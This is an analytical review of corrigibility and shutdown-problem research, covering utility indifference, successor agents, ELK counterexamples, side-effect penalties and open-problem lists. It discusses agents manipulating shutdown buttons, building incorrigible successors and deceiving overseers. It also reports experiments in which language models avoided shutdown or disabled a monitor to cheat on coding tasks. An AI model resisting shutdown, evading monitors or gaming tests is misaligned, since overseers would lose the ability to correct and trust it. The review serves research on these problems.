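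This is consistent with Theorem 4, under which the agent won't accept a loss to change the chance of a press. Losses are calculated supposing there is no press, and on that basis the arm is a gain of 5. Armstrong had recommended a quantum measurement partly to keep the probability of the event constant. With a button that people press, the probability can change, because the agent can make a press more likely after some results than others.

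### How the authors mark these failures

Even people who read only the abstract learn that the problem is unsolved. Few of the biomedical papers that ter Riet and colleagues read were as open in their abstracts. Putting the warning in the abstract also helped it reach people who didn't open the paper, because MIRI reproduced the abstract in full in *New paper*, the October 2014 blog post announcing it.

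The abstract is much vaguer than the body, though. It concludes that no proposal has "yet been demonstrated to satisfy all of our intuitive desiderata". Theorem 6 proves that the corrected utility function fails, but the abstract could mean only that nobody has yet proved that a proposal meets the desiderata. The abstract also doesn't name utility indifference. Someone considering the method would have to read further to learn that it has a known failure.

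Readers who go further can hardly miss the failures, because three of the six theorems describe them and two sections are headed "Failure to Preserve Shutdown Behavior" and "Perverse Manipulation Incentives". The most useful warning comes straight after Theorem 4, where a reader might reasonably think the problem of manipulation is solved. The authors explain that the theorem seems to satisfy the second and third desiderata but doesn't, and they point to the coin example. When they first describe manipulative actions, they also warn that many won't have the form their theorems cover.

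They then say which failures they think someone could fix. The coin problem "may be fixable" if the agent uses counterfactual reasoning. The agent currently infers what the coin probably showed from the fact that nobody pressed the button. It could instead work out what the same coin toss would have been worth if nobody had pressed the button. Tails would then still be worth nothing, and the agent would gain nothing from the arm. The paper leaves the details to future work.

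They are less hopeful about obedient successors, because indifference depends on compensating the agent for any loss in shutdown value. It also isn't clear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors obedient, and the five desiderata don't specify this. An agent that makes no effort is dangerous, but one that puts obedience above everything else might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Defining S would be hard too. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building could keep parts of the agent running for days.

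The authors also reject adding penalties for deception, but on weaker grounds. They argue that an agent with a motive to deceive would look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover, and they compare the idea to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The argument is reasonable but isn't a proof, and they describe their analysis as being at a "very preliminary stage". Theorem 6 applies to every use of the indifference formula in this model, whereas a researcher who wants to try penalties has a serious objection to answer.

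### What the failures don't prove

Soares and colleagues say twice that they don't expect anyone to use these techniques to install a shutdown button on a real agent. Their model is a toy for studying incentives, and they think it quite likely that researchers will eventually represent corrigible reasoning in a framework that looks "nothing like" theirs. Their theorems assume an agent that maximizes an explicit utility function, so the results don't apply directly to systems that work differently. The authors still expect the underlying incentive to resist correction to be a problem in any framework. The theorems don't establish that broader claim, which depends on the paper's general argument about goals and shutdown.

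They also do not prove that the shutdown problem is impossible to solve. They show that a fixed reward and one way of making an agent indifferent both fail. They come closest to a general claim when they write that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of N and S in the form they studied can meet all the desiderata. The conflict between obedient successors and normal behaviour is more general, since it affects any agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximizer until someone presses the button. But a designer could relax that requirement and let the agent give up a little normal utility, and the authors suggest that solutions might abandon utility maximization altogether.

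It is therefore fair to cite the paper as evidence that particular methods fail, but not that every method must. The philosopher David Thorstad cites the paper in this way in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), to support the claim that known interventions are insufficient. He argues that existing arguments, including formal ones, need substantial extra assumptions to show that it is difficult to design a competent agent we could shut down before it caused a catastrophe. Some later researchers have claimed to meet most or all of the desiderata under certain conditions, as in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025).

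### A failure that comes from logic

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff had described a failure that rules out a class of designs. They were studying *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't examine every action the successor will ever take, so it needs a general argument:

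1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Anything that these axioms prove to be safe really is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove step 2, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a set of axioms that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. An agent that could prove step 2 for every action could therefore prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, and so on.

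Theorem 6 depends on a particular formula, so a researcher can try another one. Changing the details of a proof-based agent won't remove the Löbian obstacle as long as the agent needs to trust its own axioms in this way. But the obstacle applies only to agents that require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities avoid it. He didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues have since sketched basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. A builder who read only about the obstacle might abandon designs it doesn't apply to.

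*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, calls the paper an "early draft" and part of a series on open problems. Those labels mean that the text may change and that the larger question is unsolved. Neither label is a reason to doubt the obstacle the paper describes, because it rests on Löb's theorem, which is already proven.

### A failure for every strategy

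ARC's December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, goes through nine training strategies and gives at least one counterexample to each, but contains few proofs.

Its main example is an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences that look good. Some approved sequences might replace the diamond with a fake. ARC therefore wants to train a *reporter* that can use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

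ARC hopes for a reporter that translates this information honestly into human terms. Most of the strategies are attempts to favour it over one that predicts what people would believe, since both can earn the same reward in training. Five of them show how the argument develops:

| Strategy | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently. | A reporter that imitates people gets all of these right. |
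| Ask a person to operate the vault and try to fool others, then have that person label what happened. | The reporter could learn to spot every trick that a human might think of, but miss one that depends on physics no human knows. |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first. | The predictor may learn things that the assistants couldn't discover and explain with a similar amount of computing power. |
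| Penalize complicated reporters. | If the predictor is large enough, translating its information could be more complicated than imitating a person. |
| Penalize reporters that need a lot of computation. | Imitating a person might not need much computation on the training questions. |

The format makes the failures hard to overlook. Every heading that begins "Strategy" is followed by one that begins "Counterexample". When a strategy is meant to fix an earlier problem, ARC usually explains how. Someone with a new idea can check whether it resembles one to which ARC has already found a counterexample.

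ARC also defines what counts as a failure. The model must understand the question, its answer must be clearly wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. If it is unclear whether the diamond counts as "in the room", for example, the model's answer doesn't count as a failure. But the scenario only has to be plausible, not likely, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case.

The counterexamples are stories about what a model might learn, so they are weaker evidence than Theorem 6. ARC leaves many of them informal but says it should always be possible to make them more precise. If it couldn't do so for one of them, it would conclude that it had probably relied too much on intuition. Despite nine failures, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, though his co-authors had different views.

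ARC also says which counterexamples it finds least convincing. The ninth strategy penalizes reporters whose answers to related questions are inconsistent, and ARC calls its counterexample "very far from watertight". It is similarly hopeful about penalizing computation, because the counterexample works only if the training questions are easy enough for a reporter that imitates people. A researcher pursuing the computation penalty could start by looking for harder questions, on which translating the predictor's information would take less computation than imitating a person.

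## How did later researchers use the failures reported in the corrigibility paper?

Soares and colleagues described their failures precisely enough that anyone with a new shutdown design can test it against them. The most persistent failure is that an agent using utility indifference has no reason to make its successors obey the shutdown button, as desideratum 4 requires. Over the next eleven years, researchers variously reported this failure, tried to repair it, changed the problem so that it no longer arose, or left it out.

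### Interruptions, sign errors and a literature review

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, did an early follow-up with Laurent Orseau. In 2016 they applied indifference to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If people often interrupt such an agent, it may learn to stop them. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that indifference can produce versions of popular learning algorithms that don't learn to prevent interruptions.

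According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, however, the method works only if the model of the world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. In such a model, the agent can't build a successor, so desideratum 4 doesn't apply. The failure is absent because of how Orseau and Armstrong set up the problem, and it could return in a richer model.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) looked for similar failures in agents based on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). These agents are unsure what people want. Some researchers hoped they would accept shutdown without any special correction, because they would treat the command as evidence that carrying on was a bad idea. Carey asked what would happen if a programmer had made a mistake.

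In his game, a safe action earns the human 1 point. A risky action earns 2 points in a good state of the world and loses 50 in a bad one. The two states are equally likely, and only the human knows which one holds. There is also a 10 percent chance that the agent's reward function has the wrong sign, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and ignores a shutdown command for the same reason. The fault and the bad state coincide 5 percent of the time, so the human loses an average of 2.5 points this way. Because the human can win at most 2 points, the game isn't worth playing.

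Programming the agent to obey every shutdown command makes the game worth playing again, until the agent finds a way to avoid the place where the command works. Carey then tries what he calls a "very naive" version of utility indifference, which gives the agent as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get from that point on. The agent lets the human shut it down if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. Carey adds that the same weakness would stop the agent from preserving shutdown behaviour in its subagents. Soares and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to tiny advantages in their construction example.

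Carey also considers rewarding the agent equally for shutting down and for avoiding shutdown. The agent would then be indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. The human could break the ties, but then the agent would defer to the human whenever the button was involved, which undermines the reason for giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

A year later, Everitt and colleagues left indifference's failures out of their review, which they wrote partly to help new researchers enter the field. They explain indifference in two sentences and mention no drawbacks. Elsewhere they list subagents that keep running after a shutdown as a safety problem, citing the 2015 paper, but they don't connect the problem to indifference. They do warn, citing Carey, that a CIRL agent may ignore a shutdown command. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that indifference was the safer choice.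 Everitt later co-wrote *Human Control*, which reports the failures of both methods, so the omission may have been due more to the review's short format than to disagreement.

### Repairing the failure on successors

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* starts from the failure. He writes that the 2015 designs don't meet desideratum 4, and claims that his own agents meet all five desiderata and a sixth that he adds.

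His example is an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses it 2 points after that. Each electric car always earns 1 point. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or it can build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button either earlier or later. Suppose each round of lobbying moves the button press by 0.6 of a step. To lobby, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points. Delaying the press gains about 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6 points, so the agent lobbies for a delay. If electric cars instead earn 2 points after the press, a delay gains nothing and the agent stops lobbying. If they earn 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier press.

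Holtman addresses the 2015 corrigibility paper's problem of choosing a fixed reward by adding a safety layer that makes the agent calculate the right balance itself when someone presses the button. He credits this insight to Armstrong. He proves that the layer works in "a large set of non-hostile universes", but warns that other universes may contain forces strong enough to break it. He also reports finding, in a later paper, a case where an agent meets every desideratum and is still less corrigible than one would like. So fixing all the failures reported in 2015 might still not produce a safe agent.

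Other researchers have continued to treat desideratum 4 as unsolved. *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, lists Holtman's work under utility indifference and cites the 2015 paper for the claim that indifferent agents need not avoid creating incorrigible subagents. But Carey and Everitt analyse the older formula. Rubi Hudson, in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticises Holtman's later paper for a restriction similar to Orseau and Armstrong's, although the model in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* includes the agent and its successors as ordinary parts of the world. Neither criticism identifies a mistake in Holtman's original proof. The failure may be better known than the repair because repeating it takes one sentence, while accepting or rejecting the repair means checking many pages of mathematics.

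Carey and Everitt think more highly of *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans both for being told to shut down and for not being told to, and ignores any effect its actions have on which happens. A simple version adds the normal utility it expects if the button isn't pressed to the shutdown utility it expects if it is. In the 2015 construction example, the obedient software scores 99.9 + 0 = 99.9 and the disobedient software scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent chooses the obedient software because there is no longer a correction to cancel the penalty.

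Causal indifference also avoids the coin problem, because it is close to the counterfactual fix that Soares and colleagues suggested. However, a causally indifferent agent loses the 0.1 of normal utility that an agent maximizing N would have kept.

The remaining weakness, according to *Human Control*, is that a causally indifferent agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed. If reporting a fault takes effort and only makes people more likely to press the button, the agent will not report it. Carey and Everitt conclude that no existing algorithm met all the criteria in the 2015 paper's informal definition of corrigibility, which includes not deceiving the programmers. This is a different test from the paper's five desiderata.

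They also propose a new definition, under which an agent is *shutdown instructable* if it shuts down whenever the human asks, ensures that the human asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and can always stop without doing harm. Shutting down includes shutting down any subagents, so preventing disobedient successors becomes part of obeying the command. The definition still permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

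Carey and Everitt provide an algorithm that satisfies this definition, but it needs the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that this is unsatisfactory, because corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the designers get that function wrong.

### Two recent claims

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson departs from indifference by rewarding the agent as if it had refused to shut down and adding a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it goes straight to its target and refuses any shutdown command, 9 if it first makes a detour to disable the command, and 5 if it goes straight and accepts. Under its original goal, it does best by going straight and refusing. Hudson scores each route as if the robot will refuse, so going straight is worth 10 and the detour 9, and then adds, say, 0.1 for accepting. The best option becomes going straight and accepting,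 at 10.1. The robot receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and doesn't care about later rewards, so it gains nothing by surviving.

Hudson claims that this meets desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5, and offers an extension for desideratum 4. The extension penalizes any action that creates an agent without the same property, and the penalty is larger than anything the original agent could gain from the action. No correction cancels this penalty, unlike the one in the 2015 construction example.

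The weakness is that the designers have to know which actions create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition for future work and suggests that, for now, designers could count actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This wouldn't cover ordinary control software like that in the 2015 example, so the agent could still write a version that ignored the shutdown button. Hudson similarly argues against penalizing every way of blocking a shutdown signal, because nobody can list them all. None of the paper's three experiments involves an agent that builds another one, so only the theory supports the claim about successors.

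*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) claimed the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. In this game, the agent can act with the switch disabled, wait for the human's approval or turn itself off. Nayebi scores the agent on deference, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that prevent the task from outweighing safety.

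Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the agent's deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for not waiting, with a weight of 11. The deference score then favors waiting by 22 points, while the task can make a difference of at most 20, so the agent waits even if it is sure that the human will stop it.

Nayebi proves that the agent meets desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a single round. Another theorem is meant to cover desideratum 4 in games with many rounds, where the agent can create other agents. It is also meant to limit the chance of a violation if the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. But the agent always waits for approval when it can, which is close to the constant deference that Carey had rejected. Desideratum 5 now means doing the task as well as possible under that restriction. Someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised for long periods might not accept this as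 a solution.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function of a certain kind can meet all five desiderata, and presents this as a generalization of the 2015 results. Soares and colleagues showed only that particular designs fail, though readers could easily take Nayebi's description to mean that they had proved a narrower impossibility theorem. Nayebi's theorem also depends on assumptions, including that catastrophes earn the agent some reward and that it can rewrite its reward to more than twice the normal maximum. It can't apply to every agent that maximizes a single number, because Nayebi's own agent does that.

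Holtman and Hudson describe the 2015 result more accurately. Holtman says only that "the designs considered" failed to meet desideratum 4, and Hudson credits the paper with showing how hard it is to define a suitable utility function.

### A narrower shutdown problem

Researchers can also avoid the failure by setting themselves a smaller problem. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. These conditions correspond to desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5. The agent in the 2015 construction example could satisfy all of them and still write software that ignores the button, unless shutting itself down also requires shutting down the machines.

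Starting with the smaller problem of shutting down the agent, but not its successors, is reasonable, since an agent that won't shut down is unlikely to build successors that will. But people call both versions "the shutdown problem", so someone who reads that a design solves it needs to check whether the solution covers successors.

Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent preferences only between possible futures that last equally long, so it has no preference between a shorter future and a longer one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained agents on this principle in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose at random between the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

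Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their jobs. If a short game has one coin and a longer one has two, an agent that picks each length half the time collects 1.5 coins on average, while one that always picks the longer game collects two. If the longer game had 100 coins, the first agent would still pick it only half the time and would average about 50. Cullen and colleagues would give it a perfect score for usefulness in both cases, because they measure performance separately for each length. Thorstad notes that they are aware of this problem.

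Some of that loss is intended, since the training should prevent an agent from blocking its own shutdown to collect more coins. The objection is stronger when staying active doesn't involve resisting anyone, such as when a robot recharges its battery to finish a job. Hudson also mentions a possible loss of performance and says the approach doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

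Thorstad narrows the problem further because he is interested in whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He asks only that agents shut down on request when their actions would lead to such a catastrophe, that they don't try to prevent those requests, and that they otherwise pursue their goals competently. He excludes deception, the repair of safety measures and the preservation of the programmers' control.

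He also drops the rule against causing shutdown, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe could do good by encouraging people to stop it. But that rule also guards against agents that cause harm to get themselves shut down.

### What happened to the failure

The table shows what each work does with the failure on successors.

| Work | Treatment of the failure | Desiderata it aims to meet |
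|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | Uses a model in which it can't arise | 1, 2 and 5, judging by later descriptions |
| Carey | Finds a similar failure in another framework | None. He shows how agents can violate 1 to 4. |
| Everitt and colleagues | Present indifference without it | None, as a review |
| *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* | Claims to repair it | All five, and a sixth |
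| *Human Control* | Reports it, then includes subagents in the definition of shutdown | Its own definition instead |
| Thornley, as Thorstad reports him | Has no condition on successors | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Claims to repair it if designers can identify the relevant actions | 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an extension for 4 |
| Nayebi | Claims to repair it | All five, with 4 only in games of many rounds |
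| Thorstad | Leaves it outside the scope of his paper | 1 and 2 in catastrophic situations, and 5 |

Several researchers understood the failure and designed something to fix it, and Holtman names it as the issue he set out to resolve. This suggests that the warning was effective, but it doesn't show that published failures usually have this effect. The 2015 paper is famous largely because it describes a problem it couldn't solve, so it attracts people who want to solve that problem and would naturally discuss the failures. The table would not include anyone whom the failures put off.

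Researchers who propose a solution also benefit from restating the failure, because it shows why their work is needed. Those who want to use a method have less reason to discuss its faults, so papers that rely on indifference for some other purpose would be a better test of whether reporting a failure changes later work.

The 2015 authors also had unusually direct contact with some of these researchers. Armstrong co-wrote the 2016 paper. MIRI, where the other three authors worked, supported Carey's research. Carey thanks Nate Soares for comments on a draft, and Soares also commented on *Human Control*. These researchers might have known about the failures even if the paper had described them less clearly.

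### Is shutdown really so difficult?

The problem may be less important than these efforts suggest if Thorstad is right that the arguments for its difficulty need extra assumptions. He does accept, though, that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.

The 2015 paper gives the most familiar argument, that an agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them. The argument therefore also needs a premise about what agents value and how much.

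Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake in the original study, and that most of the models gave little cause for concern.

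*Corrigibility Transformation* reports an experiment suggesting that the behaviour isn't limited to one or two models. Hudson gave three other models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time on average. The rate fell to 1 percent when the prompt instead described Hudson's transformed goal. This supports Thorstad in one respect, since different instructions nearly eliminated the problem, but it also shows that models can readily disable a safeguard when their instructions make passing a test the goal.

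Thorstad then discusses two formal results. In one, Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant it has found but drops it when told to. An urgent request could also change the agent's beliefs, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

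The other result, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), concerns situations unlike any in an agent's training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown, they can construct others that favour a state the agent can keep returning to, so the functions that favour shutdown may be a small minority. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible because AI systems learn general concepts. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

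Carey's game helps to show why the reply to Thornley matters. An agent with the correct reward function will take the risky action only if it thinks the chance of the bad state is below about 2 percent. Otherwise, it expects to score more from the safe action, which gives 1 point. An urgent warning should therefore stop it, as Thorstad expects. An agent with the sign error thinks the bad state is worth 54 points, so a warning that the state is bad makes the risky action look even better to it.

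Thorstad allows for a reply of this kind, but says its defenders need to state and support the assumption that agents will be so badly confused about what people want, or care so little about it. Carey thinks some errors in an agent's design are quite realistic. He also argues that people need a shutdown button precisely for when every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent having the right reward function.

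## What do lists of open problems claim, and do they steer research?

An open-problem list consists mainly of unanswered questions, whereas the 2015 corrigibility paper leaves a few open alongside its proofs. A list's authors claim that each question matters and that nobody has answered it. Some also claim that existing partial answers fail, and explain why. Readers have to check these claims in different ways. For example, a list might include the question of how to use a model's internal activity to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Readers have to judge whether the question matters, but they can search the literature for an answer and test the claim that a particular detector fails by running it.

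### What an entry tells a builder

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's research agenda. It covers problems chosen because researchers could make progress on them immediately, few people were studying them, they mattered for alignment in particular, and people couldn't safely leave them to AI systems. One is to find good "logical priors", meaning sensible starting probabilities for logical statements, which a reasoner with limited time could approximate. The uncertainty involved is like knowing exactly how a complicated machine works but not where a ball dropped into it will come out, because you haven't worked through all the steps.

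Soares and Fallenstein mention three attempts. One group defined a desirable set of probabilities, but two other researchers showed that no program can approximate it, so a builder knows not to try. Soares and Fallenstein say only that neither of the other two proposals "seems fully satisfactory", and the reader has to look up another paper for details.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give more reasons. Their entry on side effects begins with a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box, and will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designers could penalize breaking vases, but they couldn't list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues suggest several general remedies and find faults in most of them:

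- The designers could penalize any difference from how the world was at the start. The robot would then resist all change, including changes made by people.
- They could penalize any difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But stopping suddenly can be dangerous, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy.
- They could penalize the robot's *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely its actions control the future. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, and a robot might break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

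These are predictions from thought experiments. Amodei and colleagues say there was little earlier work on side effects and call their suggestions preliminary. They also propose a first experiment, in which an agent moves a block through a toy environment full of vases. The layout is randomized each time so that the agent can't just learn one route.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had far more experience to draw on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that people would judge more favourably. Casper and colleagues label 13 of their 23 problems "tractable" and ten "fundamental". Developers might solve a tractable problem by doing RLHF better, but a fundamental one requires a different method or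 additional safeguards. They admit that the distinction is not sharp. One sentence in the paper seems to be missing a "not", so it literally says that RLHF could fully address the fundamental problems.

In their entry on types of feedback, which they label fundamental, they explain the drawbacks of five types. Suppose people compare two kinds of answer. They always value A at 1. They value B at 10 in 40 percent of cases, but overlook its merits and value it at 0 in the rest. A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, even though B's average value is 4. Numerical scores would capture the difference, but people find scoring harder and do it less consistently.

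Sharkey and colleagues give builders the most useful detail. Their entry on sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, names eight limitations. The first is that the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity too poorly. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues also explain why the obvious repairs fall short. Larger autoencoders are expensive, and in the extreme they would have a separate feature for every piece of data, which would explain nothing. Another group added "error nodes" to account for whatever the autoencoder misses, but these are hard to interpret.

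The two later lists are more useful partly because researchers had tried more by then. Nobody could have reported in 2016 how a side-effects penalty performed if hardly anyone had built one.

### What "open" meant on the Erdős Problems website

Mathematics is a good place to test whether people can trust the word "open", because a proof usually settles a question. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website, originally intended for his own use, to track them.

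In October 2025, the mathematician Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of Paul Erdős's open problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find old solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had "solved 10 open Paul Erdős problems", according to Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found “solutions for ten previously unsolved problems”*, but the model had found solutions that already existed.

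Weil's mistake was easier to make because "open" sounds as if it means "nobody has solved this". On Bloom's site it meant something much weaker, though still useful to know. According to a description quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), it meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and failed to find one.

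Feng and colleagues tested the label on a larger scale in December 2025, when they ran a Google DeepMind system on all 700 problems then marked open. Human experts could judge 200 of its answers definitely right or wrong, and 63 were technically correct. Of these, 50 answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. Eight of the other 13 were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* later gave the split as four new solutions and nine old ones, which fits Feng and colleagues' warning that they might have missed earlier work.

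The system was most likely to answer the easy problems, which other people were also most likely to have answered, so these results don't mean that most of the open problems already had solutions. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of them, apparently without its authors realising. Erdős himself had resolved another, Problem 333, in 1977, but two enthusiasts announced on Christmas Day 2025 that an AI model had been the first to solve it.

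The statement of a problem can also be wrong. Bloom copied Problem 75 accurately from a paper by Erdős, but the paper's wording was flawed, so the system's correct proof solved a different problem from the one Erdős intended.

The label "open" can also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 652 unsolved problems among the 1,217 on the site. Bloom chose 68 problems for Epoch's benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*. That October, a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs solved many of them. Bloom can change a problem's status the same day, but readers of a published paper see the list as it was when the authors finished it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that later developments will supersede some of their technical claims.

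A further difficulty in AI safety is that researchers often disagree about what would count as a solution. Several have claimed to meet all five desiderata for corrigibility, but others still treat the fourth as unsolved.

### From the vase to the benchmark

The side-effects entry in *Concrete Problems* has visibly influenced later work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) cites it and includes a small environment, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment. In its scoring, the agent gets 45 points for taking the shortest route, which pushes the box into a corner where it is permanently stuck, and 43 for pushing the box aside. A penalty hidden from the agent reduces the true value of the shortest route to 35.

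Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested a kind of interference that Amodei and colleagues had warned about in 2016. In the experiment, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for making the starting state unreachable takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

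Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive, but Krakovna and colleagues found a problem the 2016 entry doesn't mention. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise have broken. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back to break, because that brings the world closer to the one in which it did nothing. Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, and to include the action's delayed effects.

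They also changed how to measure damage. A penalty for making the earlier state unreachable is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach every possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the comparison state, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. The sum covers every state x in the set S. Three vases, each whole or broken, have eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, a penalty of 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but if all states count equally, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is still less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

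This method leaves some of the problems warned about in 2016 unresolved. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for a step. The agent therefore receives no penalty at the moment it stops, even if stopping means dropping a heavy box, although it may have received one for picking the box up. The measure also depends on how the designers divide the world into states, and Amodei and colleagues had warned that such choices could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant change. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have solved the side-effects problem, and say there may be bad incentives they haven't considered.

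Their own warning has had less influence. They point out that pushing the Sokoban box in either direction is, strictly speaking, irreversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. A simple penalty on irreversibility therefore fails in that environment. But *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses the same environment to test language models, describes the task as a choice between reversible and irreversible actions. A builder who read only that description could reasonably choose the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues had shown not to work.

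### Directing research or predicting it

This trail shows that later researchers read the list. Krakovna and colleagues even begin with its example of an agent carrying a box past some vases. But the trail doesn't show that these researchers would have worked on something else without the list. Amodei and colleagues cite an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents", and researchers had been studying how to keep agents from making irreversible mistakes since at least 2012.

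The papers that cite the list aren't all independent. Krakovna, Alex Turner and Rohin Shah tried out early versions of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), another side-effects benchmark. Turner and Shah also gave feedback on *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). A small group who knew each other's work might have pursued the problem without the list, so counting citations could overstate its influence.

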